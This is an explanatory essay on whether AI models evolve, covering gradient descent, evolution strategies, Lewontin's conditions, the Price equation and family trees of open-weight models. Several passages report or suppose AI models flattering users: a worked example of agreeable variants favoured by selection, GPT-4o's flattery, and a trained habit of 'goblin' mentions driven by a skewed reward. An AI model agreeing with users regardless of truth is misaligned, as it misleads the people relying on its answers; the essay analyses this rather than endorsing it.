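# Whether current AI systems evolve: designed learning, self-modification and open-ended evolution

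## Programmed, trained and evolved software

Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) in public use, including the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, runs on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training sets those numbers. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether such systems also evolve, as animals and viruses do. Some regard AI as something that people breed, with developers deciding which versions continue. Others think it is close to evolving outside anyone's control. This disagreement affects how seriously each side takes fears of a runaway system. It arises partly because "programmed", "trained", "grown" and "evolved" describe different processes, and a single AI product usually involves more than one.

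### Three routes to the same rule

In the programming language Python, quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with. A programmer can write a rule that stores the opening mark and prints the same mark at the end, and anyone who reads the program can see why it works. Ordinary software consists of rules like this. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a person specifically programmed that feature.

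Training can produce the same rule without anyone telling the network about quotation marks. Developers feed a network a large amount of Python code, and a procedure adjusts the network's numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained small networks with most of their numbers forced to zero, then looked for the parts responsible for closing a quotation. They found a tiny mechanism that detects the type of the opening mark and copies it to the end, much as the programmer's version would.

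Variation and selection could also find the rule. An engineer would make several copies of a network, each with small random changes, test how well each copy closes quotations, keep the best and repeat. Nobody writes the rule here either, or calculates which way the numbers should change. Engineers call such methods evolutionary search, although evolution by natural selection has further conditions.

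### Weights and gradient descent

A neural network consists of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results together with an offset, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In symbols, y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the offset and y is the output. The weights and the offset are both adjustable, and people usually use "the weights" to mean both. One unit does very little, but a network with billions of weights, arranged in layers, can produce an essay or a working program.

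Developers train a network by reducing its loss, a number that falls as the network's output gets closer to what they asked for. The standard method is gradient descent. For every weight, it computes the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) gives the rule as new value = old value − learning rate × slope. The learning rate is a preset number that controls the size of the step. Backpropagation computes the slopes for the whole network.

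A network with a single weight w shows how a gradient descent step differs from an evolutionary step. Its loss is (w − 3)², so the best value of w is 3. Training starts at w = 0, where the loss is 9. The slope of the loss is 2(w − 3), which is −6 at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. At 0.6 the slope is −4.8, so the second step moves the weight to 1.08 and the loss drops to about 3.69. The steps shrink as the curve flattens near 3.

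An evolutionary step from the same starting point tries a few values, such as −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Their losses are 12.25, 9 and 6.25, so the procedure keeps 0.5. The next round tries 0, 0.5 and 1, and keeps 1. The method doesn't require computing a slope, so it works wherever somebody can score the candidates, even if the score is only pass or fail. Its drawback is the number of trials it needs when there are many weights. A single weight can only go up or down, but a billion weights can change together in so many combinations that a handful of random tries samples almost none of them.

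The two procedures are nevertheless more similar than they look. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that a network undergoing small random mutations, each kept only if the loss does not rise, follows a form of gradient descent when averaged over many runs. With one weight, for example, the procedure rejects the half of mutations that raise the loss and keeps the rest, so the average move is downhill by σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the mutations. The match is exact only as mutations shrink towards zero, though the researchers' simulations also showed it with mutations of ordinary size. It does not carry over to schemes in which several networks exchange information or in which mutations rewire the network.

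The proof also doesn't require a population, because it works with a single network that is repeatedly mutated and tested. Engineers can therefore use "evolved" for a process in which nothing reproduces, so the label on a training method is weak evidence about whether AI evolves in the biologist's sense.

### From training to use

Developers train a large model in stages. The first is pre-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes as exposing the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model mainly practises predicting the next word. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

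Post-training then adapts the base model. In fine-tuning, developers continue training it on narrower material, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. Anthropic, for example, reports in its Transparency Hub that it pre-trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large and diverse datasets and then post-trained it towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

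Most of this training uses gradient descent, but some uses other methods. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of up to 8 billion weights by random variation. In each round, their program made 30 variants of a model by adding random noise to every weight, then scored each variant on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. (For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.) The program then moved the original weights by an average of the 30 noise patterns, weighted by how well each variant had scored. This raised one model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement-learning run. For another model, with 1 billion weights, the gap was much smaller, 16.8% against 14.5%.

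Countdown is a single arithmetic puzzle, so these figures don't show which method is better in general. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes fine-tuning by evolution strategies as competitive with reinforcement learning in many domains. But Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, report a serious drawback, the loss of abilities that a model had before. For the question of evolution, the scores matter less than what happens to the 30 variants. Each contributes to one update of one set of weights, and the program discards it before the next round.

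After training, the developer deploys the model, usually with its weights fixed. The model may still seem to learn as the text of a conversation changes, since it can pick up a user's name or copy a format from two examples. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, points out that this adaptation is temporary and leaves the model's internal parameters unchanged.

Many products now combine the model with other software. An agent is a model joined to a scaffold, a layer of ordinary code that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. A coding agent, for example, can open files, run a test, read the error message and try again. The scaffold passes each result back to the model as new text, and the model's output determines what the scaffold does next. An agent can therefore behave differently from one week to the next because its notes or tools have changed, while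 its weights stay the same.

### In what sense AI is programmed

People often respond to talk of evolving AI by saying that AI is "merely programmed", which is accurate for parts of the system. Engineers write the training code, choose the data and the network's architecture, and define the loss or the reward. They write the scaffold line by line. They also write instructions in plain English that the model receives along with the user's request. Unlike with code, nothing guarantees that the model will follow these instructions, although it usually does.

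The reply is wrong if it means that somebody wrote the model's behaviour. OpenAI says that it designs the rules of training, not the specific behaviours. Its models developed an unintended habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained that personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets that its staff audited, the reward tended to score answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them.

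The habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the answers the reward applied to. It rose at nearly the same relative rate in answers given without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI also found creature words in the examples it later used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. The company withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so staff added a written instruction to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to curb the mentions of goblins. People had caused the behaviour without knowing it, and they could remove the cause once they found it. The case fits poorly with descriptions of AI systems as either "merely programmed" or beyond their makers' control.

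Researchers can work out only parts of a network's behaviour from its weights. The circuit that closes quotation marks is among the clearest cases, but OpenAI notes that the networks in its experiment are much smaller than leading models and that large parts of their computation remain unexplained. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers identified over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Researchers can now explain small pieces of the learned structure of neural networks, so Erden and Faltings overstate when they call it completely incomprehensible, though for a whole commercial model they are not far off. This opacity is not evidence of evolution, because gradient descent produces it in a single network that has no offspring or competitors.

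### In what sense AI is grown

The opposite slogan, which Amodei attributes to Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, is that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares this to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. A gardener picks the species and provides water, light and a trellis, but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. Similarly, Amodei argues, developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the model emerge from these.

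This comparison correctly describes what developers do and don't know about their systems, as the goblins illustrate, but it misleads in a few respects about the process. A plant grows by its own metabolism, from an inherited genome, and keeps growing when the gardener leaves. A network's weights change only while someone runs the training code, which adjusts them to improve a score that people defined. Unlike gardeners, developers can also stop the run, go back to a saved copy or train again with a different reward, as OpenAI did with its goblins.

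A single plant grows but does not evolve, since evolution takes place over generations. A bacterial colony does both, because its members copy themselves, mutate and compete as the colony spreads. Gradient descent on one network resembles the plant in this respect. Someone can therefore accept that AI is "grown" without accepting that it evolves. To show that it evolves, they would need to find copying and competition somewhere else, perhaps among successive models.

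### One model from training to retirement

Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and has since retired, went through every stage. Anthropic labels such models with a snapshot date and states that models with the same date do not change. For its newer models, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* sets out the same policy in more detail: the weights behind a model name stay fixed, an updated version gets a new name, and only the surrounding software, such as safety filters, may change. This is one company's rule, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers who keep their systems current after release through continual fine-tuning, so a product name alone does not guarantee that the weights are unchanged. Changes that a system makes to itself after release fall under self-modification, which is a separate question.

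The dates for Claude 3 Opus come from three Anthropic pages: *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, *Model deprecations* and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

| Date | Event | The weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before 29 February 2024 | Pre-training and post-training, on data up to August 2023 | Change throughout training |
| 29 February 2024 | Snapshot date in the model's name, claude-3-opus-20240229 | Fixed from this version on |
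| March 2024 | Public release | Fixed |
| 30 June 2025 | Anthropic tells developers of the coming retirement | Fixed |
| 5 January 2026 | Retirement, with continued access for paying subscribers and, on request, for developers | Fixed, and Anthropic has committed to preserving them |

Users' conversations with Claude 3 Opus did not change its weights in the 22 months between its release and retirement. Developers who wanted a better model had to switch to another one, and Anthropic now recommends Claude Opus 4.8 as the replacement.

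## What evolution by natural selection requires

Claude 3 Opus stayed the same after its release, but Anthropic has since released a series of newer models, and people often call such a series evolution. In everyday speech, the word can describe almost any gradual change. Biologists use it more narrowly for evolution by natural selection, in which a population changes because some members leave more offspring than others and offspring resemble their parents. This description doesn't mention genes or living tissue, so it could apply to software that meets the conditions.

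### Lewontin's three conditions

The most cited list of conditions comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three principles:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Heredity: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more. In Lewontin's phrase, "fitness is heritable".

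Suppose fast rabbits escape foxes more often and so leave more young. If all rabbits ran equally fast, there would be nothing to select. If speed made no difference to survival, fast rabbits would leave no more young than slow ones. And if speed depended only on what a rabbit ate, fast rabbits would not pass their speed on to their young, and the next generation would be no faster than the last.

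Fitness here means the expected number of offspring, which can differ from the actual number. An animal with an even chance of leaving no young or ten has a fitness of five. When lightning kills a fast rabbit and spares a slow one, the slow one leaves more young by luck, and biologists call the resulting change in the population drift.

Lewontin's conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on by teaching as well as by genes. They also don't require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster, because its share of the population rises.

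The process doesn't need organisms either. Lewontin describes experiments in which the biologist Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed an enzyme with the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The enzyme copied any RNA in the mixture and occasionally made mistakes. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With that chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes, so the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA would grow about 35-fold in 20 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

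Lewontin wrote that a population will change for as long as the three principles hold. In 1985 he restated them in terms of resemblance, requiring only that offspring be more like their parents than like unrelated individuals. In that form the claim is slightly too strong. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a counterexample in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of his textbook *Philosophy of Biology*. Taller individuals might have slightly more offspring, but those offspring might tend to be slightly shorter than their parents. The two effects can cancel and leave the population unchanged.

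### Replicators

The biologist Richard Dawkins put copying at the centre of his account of evolution and called anything that is copied a replicator. He distinguished "germ-line" replicators, which can have an indefinitely long line of descendants, from "dead-end" ones, which cannot, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*. For example, a gene in an egg cell is a germ-line replicator, but the same gene in a skin cell is a dead-end one. A file of model weights fits Dawkins's definition of a replicator because people copy it.

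The philosopher David Hull added the interactor, the thing whose interaction with its environment affects which replicators get copied more. In human evolution, genes are the replicators and people are usually the interactors. For an AI model, the weights would be the replicator, and the running system that users like or dislike would be the interactor.

Godfrey-Smith once found this division helpful but now rejects it. Lewontin's conditions involve only one kind of thing, members of a population that vary, inherit and differ in reproductive success. Sexually reproducing animals meet these conditions without copying themselves, because each offspring is a new mixture. Replicators are therefore only one possible means of inheritance. So a new AI model could count as the offspring of an old one without being an exact copy, and exact copying alone isn't evolution.

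Software copying may count as reproduction even though only a pattern passes from one machine to another. The philosopher Daniel Dennett put a similar case to Godfrey-Smith, recounted in a 2011 symposium by Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues. A couple have their genomes read into a computer, which combines them as egg and sperm would. A laboratory then builds the resulting DNA and places it in an egg. Godfrey-Smith agreed that the baby is the couple's offspring. He and Dennett disagreed about whether ordinary inheritance is fundamentally a transmission of information, but neither thought that using a computer to combine the genomes prevents reproduction.

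### More and less Darwinian populations

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith defines a Darwinian population as a collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. He treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree, with populations scoring high or low on several dimensions. Clear cases, such as animals in the wild, score high on most of them. Burian's (2010) review of the book lists eight dimensions. The last three concern collectives, which are reproducing things made of smaller reproducing things, as an animal is made of cells.

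| Dimension | What it measures | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Heredity (H) | How closely offspring resemble their parents | Copying errors destroy adaptations faster than they build up |
| Variation (V) | How much the members differ | Selection has little to work on |
| Competition (α) | How far one member's success comes at another's expense | Types can spread at different rates without displacing each other |
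| Continuity (C) | Whether small changes in a trait make small changes in fitness | The population gets stuck, because no series of small improvements leads to a better design |
| Dependence on intrinsic traits (S) | Whether success comes from a member's own features or from its circumstances | Change is mostly drift |
| Bottleneck (B) | How far a new collective starts from something small, such as one cell | A new collective starts as a large, mixed piece of the old one |
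| Germ line (G) | Whether specialists do the reproducing, such as egg cells or a queen bee | Any part can reproduce |
| Integration (I) | How far the parts divide their labour and depend on one another | The collective is a loose group, like a buffalo herd |

Populations can also move along these dimensions. Dennett's example is the cells of the human body, whose single-celled ancestors competed freely. Body cells still vary, divide and pass on their features, but the body suppresses most competition between them. Whether a cell's line continues depends mainly on whether the cell is in the ovaries or testes. Godfrey-Smith calls this change "de-Darwinizing", and cancer brings back some of the competition.

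Under this scheme, asking whether AI evolves means asking how closely a group of models resembles a clear case of evolution by natural selection, and in which respects. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich use the scheme this way in *The Selfish Machine* and point out further differences that matter for technology. One is whether features pass only from parent to offspring or also between unrelated lines, as when a company borrows a competitor's idea. Another is whether designs change in small steps or in leaps. Natural selection explains less about the outcome when borrowing and leaps are more common.

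### The Price equation

George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution, published an equation in 1970 that splits any change in a population's average into a part due to differences in reproduction and a part due to changes between parent and offspring:

Δz̄ = Cov(z, w) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is a measurable trait and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is the number of descendants an individual leaves divided by the population's average number. The selection term, Cov(z, w), is the covariance of the trait and relative fitness. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants, and negative when they leave fewer. The transmission term, E_w(Δz), is the average difference in z between descendants and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of descendants.

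Take three variants of an AI model that differ in how often they agree with the user, whether or not the user is right.

| Variant | Agrees with the user (z) | Copies left | Relative fitness (w) | Agreement of each copy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The average agreement starts at 0.5. The covariance is the average of z × w minus the average of z times the average of w, which gives (0.1 + 0.5 + 1.2)/3 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. With exact copying, the transmission term is zero, so the average rises by 0.1 to 0.6. Counting the six copies directly gives the same answer, (0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.8)/6 = 0.6.

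Now suppose developers retrain every copy so that its rate of agreement falls by 0.1. The selection term is still 0.1, but the transmission term is −0.1, and the average returns to 0.5. Selection still favours agreeable models as strongly as before, even though the average is unchanged, and the average would start to rise if the developers stopped retraining.

The average can also rise without selection. If all three variants left two copies and the developers retrained each copy to agree 0.1 more often, the average would rise to 0.6. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) describes simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each new singer learns from five earlier ones. The songs become simpler in all three versions. In the first, selection favours simplicity because learners prefer teachers with simple songs. In the second, there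 is no selection because learners choose teachers at random, but they forget some of the complicated parts. In the third, selection opposes simplicity because learners prefer teachers with complicated songs, but they forget so much that the songs become simpler anyway. The three curves look almost identical. A trend across generations of AI models is therefore weak evidence of selection without information about which models left more descendants and how each descendant differed from its parent.

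As Nettle stresses, the equation is always true by definition, so it describes a change that has already happened and doesn't predict the next one. It also uses the actual number of descendants, so in a population as small as three the covariance could easily be due to chance.

### Four hard cases

Training by gradient descent changes one set of weights many times, and each version replaces the one before. Nothing reproduces, so no variant can leave more offspring than another. Godfrey-Smith points out in his 2009 book that all talk of heritability and fitness presupposes that we can say who is the parent of whom. Even if we call each version the parent of the next, every parent has exactly one offspring, so fitness never differs. The covariance in the Price equation is always zero for a population of one, so when the one-weight network described earlier moves from 0 to 0.6, the whole change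 belongs to the transmission term.

This verdict covers a single run. Developers might still train several models, keep the best and build the next generation from it, and those models could form a population. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva's (2026) results on what the training loss favours concern a single model. He extends them to competition between lines of models only by explicitly assuming heredity, variation and selection. Whether real families of models satisfy these assumptions is a separate question.

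The evolution strategies that Qiu and colleagues used on language models are between a training run and a population. The 30 variants in a round differ in their scores, but they all contribute to a single update. Heredity is missing because no variant has offspring that resemble it more than they resemble the other variants.

**A genetic algorithm.** Suppose an engineer wants a short route for a delivery van. A program generates 100 random routes, deletes the longest 50, makes a copy of each of the others with two stops swapped, and repeats. The routes vary, the shorter ones leave more descendants, and the descendants mostly resemble their parents. This is evolution by natural selection on Lewontin's definition, even though the engineer chose the goal, because his conditions leave open who or what decides which variants reproduce. (Selection by a breeder leads to different expectations from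 selection that nobody controls.)

The population of routes evolves, although the program that runs it does not. Routes can count as reproducing even though the program copies them. Genes also depend on the machinery of the cell to copy them, and Burian reports that Godfrey-Smith counts them as "scaffolded" reproducers for this reason.

A computer virus may spread to millions of machines without evolving. It meets Dawkins's definition of a replicator, but if all copies are identical, both terms of the Price equation are zero. Boudry and Friederich put most computer viruses in this class. If a programmer releases a second version that spreads faster, selection can act between the two, but it stops once one has displaced the other. For evolution to continue, new differences must keep arising. Random copying errors could in principle provide them, although digital copying is very accurate and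 many errors would break the program.

Aircraft designs vary, new designs borrow heavily from old ones, and some sell better than others. Boudry and Friederich accept that many markets meet Lewontin's minimal conditions, but they regard aircraft as a poor example of Darwinian evolution because engineers understand aerodynamics, predict what a change will do and make large changes at once. Fish hooks, an older technology, raise the same difficulty. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, note that fishermen use trial and error but also imagine how a hook of a different size would work. Much of the improvement then comes from changes made between one hook and the next, which belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, rather than from some hooks being copied more than others.

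Whether a change counts as natural selection can also depend on what one treats as the population. Morin's *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* discusses portraits, which came to show their sitters looking straight at the viewer more often. If the population is the portraits, painters may have been copying the most successful ones, which is selection. One could instead treat the painters as the population. Each may have adopted the style of his elders and made the gaze a little more direct, which is a change in transmission. Anyone who claims that AI systems evolve therefore needs to say whether the population consists of files, running agents or product lines.

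### Do learning and selection come to the same thing?

One objection to separating training from evolution is that the two share their mathematics. The simplest model of selection, the replicator dynamics, describes two types that copy themselves exactly. If type A makes up a fraction p of the population, and the types leave W_A and W_B offspring on average, the new fraction is

p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B)

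Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, has the same form. The starting belief in a hypothesis replaces p, and the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis replaces W. If A and B are equally common, and each A leaves 3 offspring while each B leaves 1, A's share rises from 50% to 75%. Similarly, suppose a ball comes from one of two equally likely urns, one with 60% red balls and the other with 20%. If the ball is red, the probability that it came from the first urn rises from 50% to 75%, because 60 and 20 are in the same ratio as 3 and 1.

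The likeness extends to language models. In Lo and Zhao (2026), *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, every member of a lineage chooses between two actions, and only those whose action suits the current environment reproduce. Suppose that the first action succeeds with probability p and that a fraction f of the lineage chooses it. The lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. Otherwise, the growth it loses each generation is

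p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

With p = 0.8 and f = 0.5, this comes to about 0.19, so the lineage grows about 18% less per generation than the best one. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The same quantity appears in the loss that language models are trained to reduce. Dalla Riva explains that this loss is the sum of an unavoidable part, which comes from the unpredictability of text, and the divergence between the true next-word probabilities and the model's.

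These results show that learning and selection can fit something to its surroundings equally well, but not that a learner contains a population. In the replicator dynamics, p is a share of individuals. In Bayes's rule it is a degree of confidence, and greater confidence in a hypothesis doesn't produce more hypotheses. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes biological evolution from trial-and-error learning by how successful variants persist. In evolution they reproduce, while in learning a central mechanism, such as a brain, registers what worked and repeats it. By this test, gradient descent counts as learning.

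Reproduction also creates more copies in which a further improvement can occur. Godfrey-Smith imagines a genetic background that needs just one more mutation to produce an eye. While the background is rare, that mutation will probably occur in an animal without it, where it won't produce an eye. Once selection has made the background common, the mutation would work in many more animals. Becoming 75% sure of a hypothesis doesn't make extra copies of it that could be improved in this way. The two simple formulas leave out this effect because they only redistribute weight among options that already exist.

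### Variation on purpose and Lamarckian inheritance

Another objection is that evolution needs blind variation, whereas engineers change AI systems on purpose. Variation is blind when it arises regardless of whether it will help, as mutations generally do, and directed when someone makes a change because they expect it to help.

Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to be blind, so the objection doesn't show that AI cannot evolve. Godfrey-Smith says that selection can work when new variants tend in some direction, even a useful one, and Boudry and Friederich agree that guided searches can supply the variation. A breeder who edited plants' genes and then let the plants compete would still be running a selection process.

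The point about foresight is stronger as a claim about degree. Under natural selection, a variant spreads because of what it does now, whatever it might lead to later. An engineer can persist with a prototype that performs worse than the current product because she expects the finished version to be better. When a result depends mostly on this kind of foresight, the engineer's reasons explain it better than differences in reproduction do. Some psychologists and philosophers have replied that thinking is itself a hidden process of trial and error. Godfrey-Smith considers this exaggerated. He argues that natural selection produced human brains, but that brains can reason and plan in ways that are not simply more variation and selection.

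Another departure from the usual biological pattern is Lamarckian inheritance, named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. For example, a blacksmith's children would be born with stronger arms because of their parent's work at the forge. Genetic inheritance in animals doesn't generally work this way, but inheritance in software easily can. If developers fine-tune a model and then copy the new weights, every copy starts with what the first one learned. The retraining in the Price example also becomes Lamarckian once the retrained copies are themselves copied.

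Learning can also influence evolution without being inherited, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. Animals that can learn a useful trick survive long enough for natural selection to spread mutations that make the trick easier to learn, although each generation still has to learn it again. Engineers have built some evolutionary algorithms that pass on what a candidate learned and others that pass on only what it started with.

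Lo and Zhao compare how fast populations adapt after their environment changes. In their Darwinian case, behaviour is fixed at birth and only selection changes the population, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. In their Lamarckian case, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn, so adaptation no longer depends on rare individuals. In what they call agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best for further learning. They prove that, if learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest in the long run and Darwinian evolution the slowest. The proof applies to a simple model with two possible actions, and nobody has measured the same ranking in commercial AI systems. If the test for choosing variants favours the wrong behaviour, generating more variants makes the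 population reach that behaviour sooner.

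## Whether families of AI models form an evolving population

Some developers publish their models' weights, so other people can download and modify them and publish the results. Unlike a single training run, this process gives open-weight models parents and offspring, sometimes over many generations. If AI models evolve by natural selection anywhere today, it is probably in these families. Closed models such as Claude also come in series, but outsiders can't copy their weights, so most of the inheritance happens inside one company.

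IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has a fairly small family. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 descendants of it on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. Eighteen derived directly from IBM's version. Five of these were fine-tuned models and thirteen were quantised copies, which store the weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, and one had many more than the other. The family spanned five generations when the researchers collected their data.

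### How traits pass from one model to another

Models can inherit from earlier models in several ways.

| Route | What the new model receives | Resemblance to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | All the weights | Exact |
| Quantisation | All the weights, rounded | Very close |
| Fine-tuning | All the weights, which further training then changes | Usually close |
| Merging | A combination of the weights of two or more models | A mixture of the parents |
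| Distillation | An older model's outputs, as training material | Partial, in behaviour only |
| Model-written text | Text by older models, mixed with other training data | Weak and hard to trace |
| Reuse of a recipe | The architecture, data or training methods | Varies widely |

The simplest way to merge two models is to average them weight by weight, so a weight of 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4. Armstrong's *Model Evolution by Natural Selection* gives the example of merging a variant fine-tuned for mathematics with one fine-tuned for programming to get a model that does well at both. Merging is the closest thing in AI to sexual reproduction, though Laufer and colleagues found it much rarer than the other ways of deriving a model.

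In distillation, developers train a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an older one, the teacher. The student does not inherit the teacher's weights and can have a different architecture. Lewontin's conditions do not require a particular mechanism of inheritance, so distillation counts as inheritance if students resemble their own teachers more than they resemble other models.

Descent is harder to establish when models learn from text that other models wrote. Dalla Riva points out that such text enters the training data of later models, and OpenAI's goblins may have spread partly this way. But web pages rarely record which model wrote them, and a new model may learn from the text of many older ones, so this is more like the spread of slang than descent from a parent.

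### The family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues collected the records of 1.86 million models. Uploaders can state which model a new one came from, and the researchers used these statements to build family trees. They used each model's metadata, a short structured text that lists features such as its licence, languages and task, as a stand-in for DNA. They scored the similarity of two models by the terms they shared, giving less weight to common terms. The main comparison covered only fine-tuning, where each model has a single parent.

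Members of the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, which is the kind of resemblance that Lewontin's 1985 version of heredity requires. But siblings were, on average, more like each other than like their parent, and random copying errors would produce the reverse. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each of its two offspring changes one at random. Each offspring shares nine traits with the parent, but the siblings usually share only eight with each other. If both offspring instead change the same trait in the same way, they share nine with the parent and all ten with each other. The sibling result therefore suggests that people who modify the same model tend to change it in similar ways.

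The clearest example is licences, which changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent–child pairs. The changes mostly ran one way, and a single ordering of the 20 most common licences accounts for 84% of them. Models tended to move from restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to permissive ones such as MIT, sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's terms. Models also went from supporting many languages to supporting only English. Their documentation became shorter, with a child's description about half as long as its parent's on average.

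Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures from the environment, such as demand for products in English. That may be right, but a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, whatever caused it. When someone fine-tunes a Gemma model and releases it under the MIT licence, permissive licences become more common even if every model has the same number of offspring. It would be evidence of selection if, for example, permissively licensed models had more offspring than restricted ones.

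The choice of traits also limits what the study can show about evolution. A licence is a label and has no effect on how a model answers questions. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from fine-tuning software, because about 30% of derived models have descriptions that mention automatic generation. The researchers suggest the weights as a source of information for later work. Their trees also omit any relationship that uploaders did not record. For example, two sizes of Qwen1.5 count as separate families, although they are versions of the same model.

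### What decides which models people copy

On Hugging Face, people decide which models to build on. Armstrong describes users merging the variants that do best on some benchmark or that they prefer talking to. The most widely used models don't always have the most offspring, however. In the Hugging Face data, the model with the most offspring was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images, while the most downloaded was a model that detects explicit images. Many websites may need such a detector without wanting to make a new one from it.

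Many of the trees are broad and shallow, although some lines reach nearly 40 generations. In a broad, shallow tree, the original model has many direct offspring, but few of those have offspring themselves. Quantised copies are especially unlikely to have any, which makes most of them dead-end replicators in Dawkins's sense. Shallow trees limit what selection can produce, because complex adaptations build up from small improvements over many generations.

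The company that owns a closed model decides how long to offer it and what to carry over into its successors, and users can influence both decisions. The Diff, a newsletter, credits users who had become emotionally attached to OpenAI's GPT-4o with keeping it in service. It argues that models stay around if they behave as though they want users to be happy. But for agreeableness to spread by selection, the favoured model must not only survive but also pass the trait on to later models, and The Diff notes that GPT-4o's flattery had since been toned down. Such retraining can cancel the effect of selection, as it did for the three agreeable variants in the Price example.

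### The assumptions in *Task Ecologies*

Dalla Riva states most precisely when a group of models would count as a Darwinian population. He treats a whole trained model as the organism, and training as its development from parent to offspring. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro instead describe training itself as a very fast kind of evolution, but a single run contains no reproduction, so Dalla Riva's choice fits Lewontin's conditions better. His proposition requires four things to hold over some period:

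1. New models inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture, training recipe or data.
2. Because of inherited modifications, lineages differ in which situations they can tell apart.
3. The better a lineage is expected to do in deployment, the more likely people are to copy it, keep it or build on it.
4. Success in deployment depends on how the whole model performs across the relevant tasks.

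The proof is short because these assumptions restate heredity, variation and differential reproduction for AI models. Predicting how the population will change requires stronger assumptions. A model's fitness must depend on its own performance and not on which rivals exist, developers must choose parents in proportion to fitness, and the tasks must stay roughly the same. Then selection tends on average to favour models that preserve more of the distinctions their tasks depend on.

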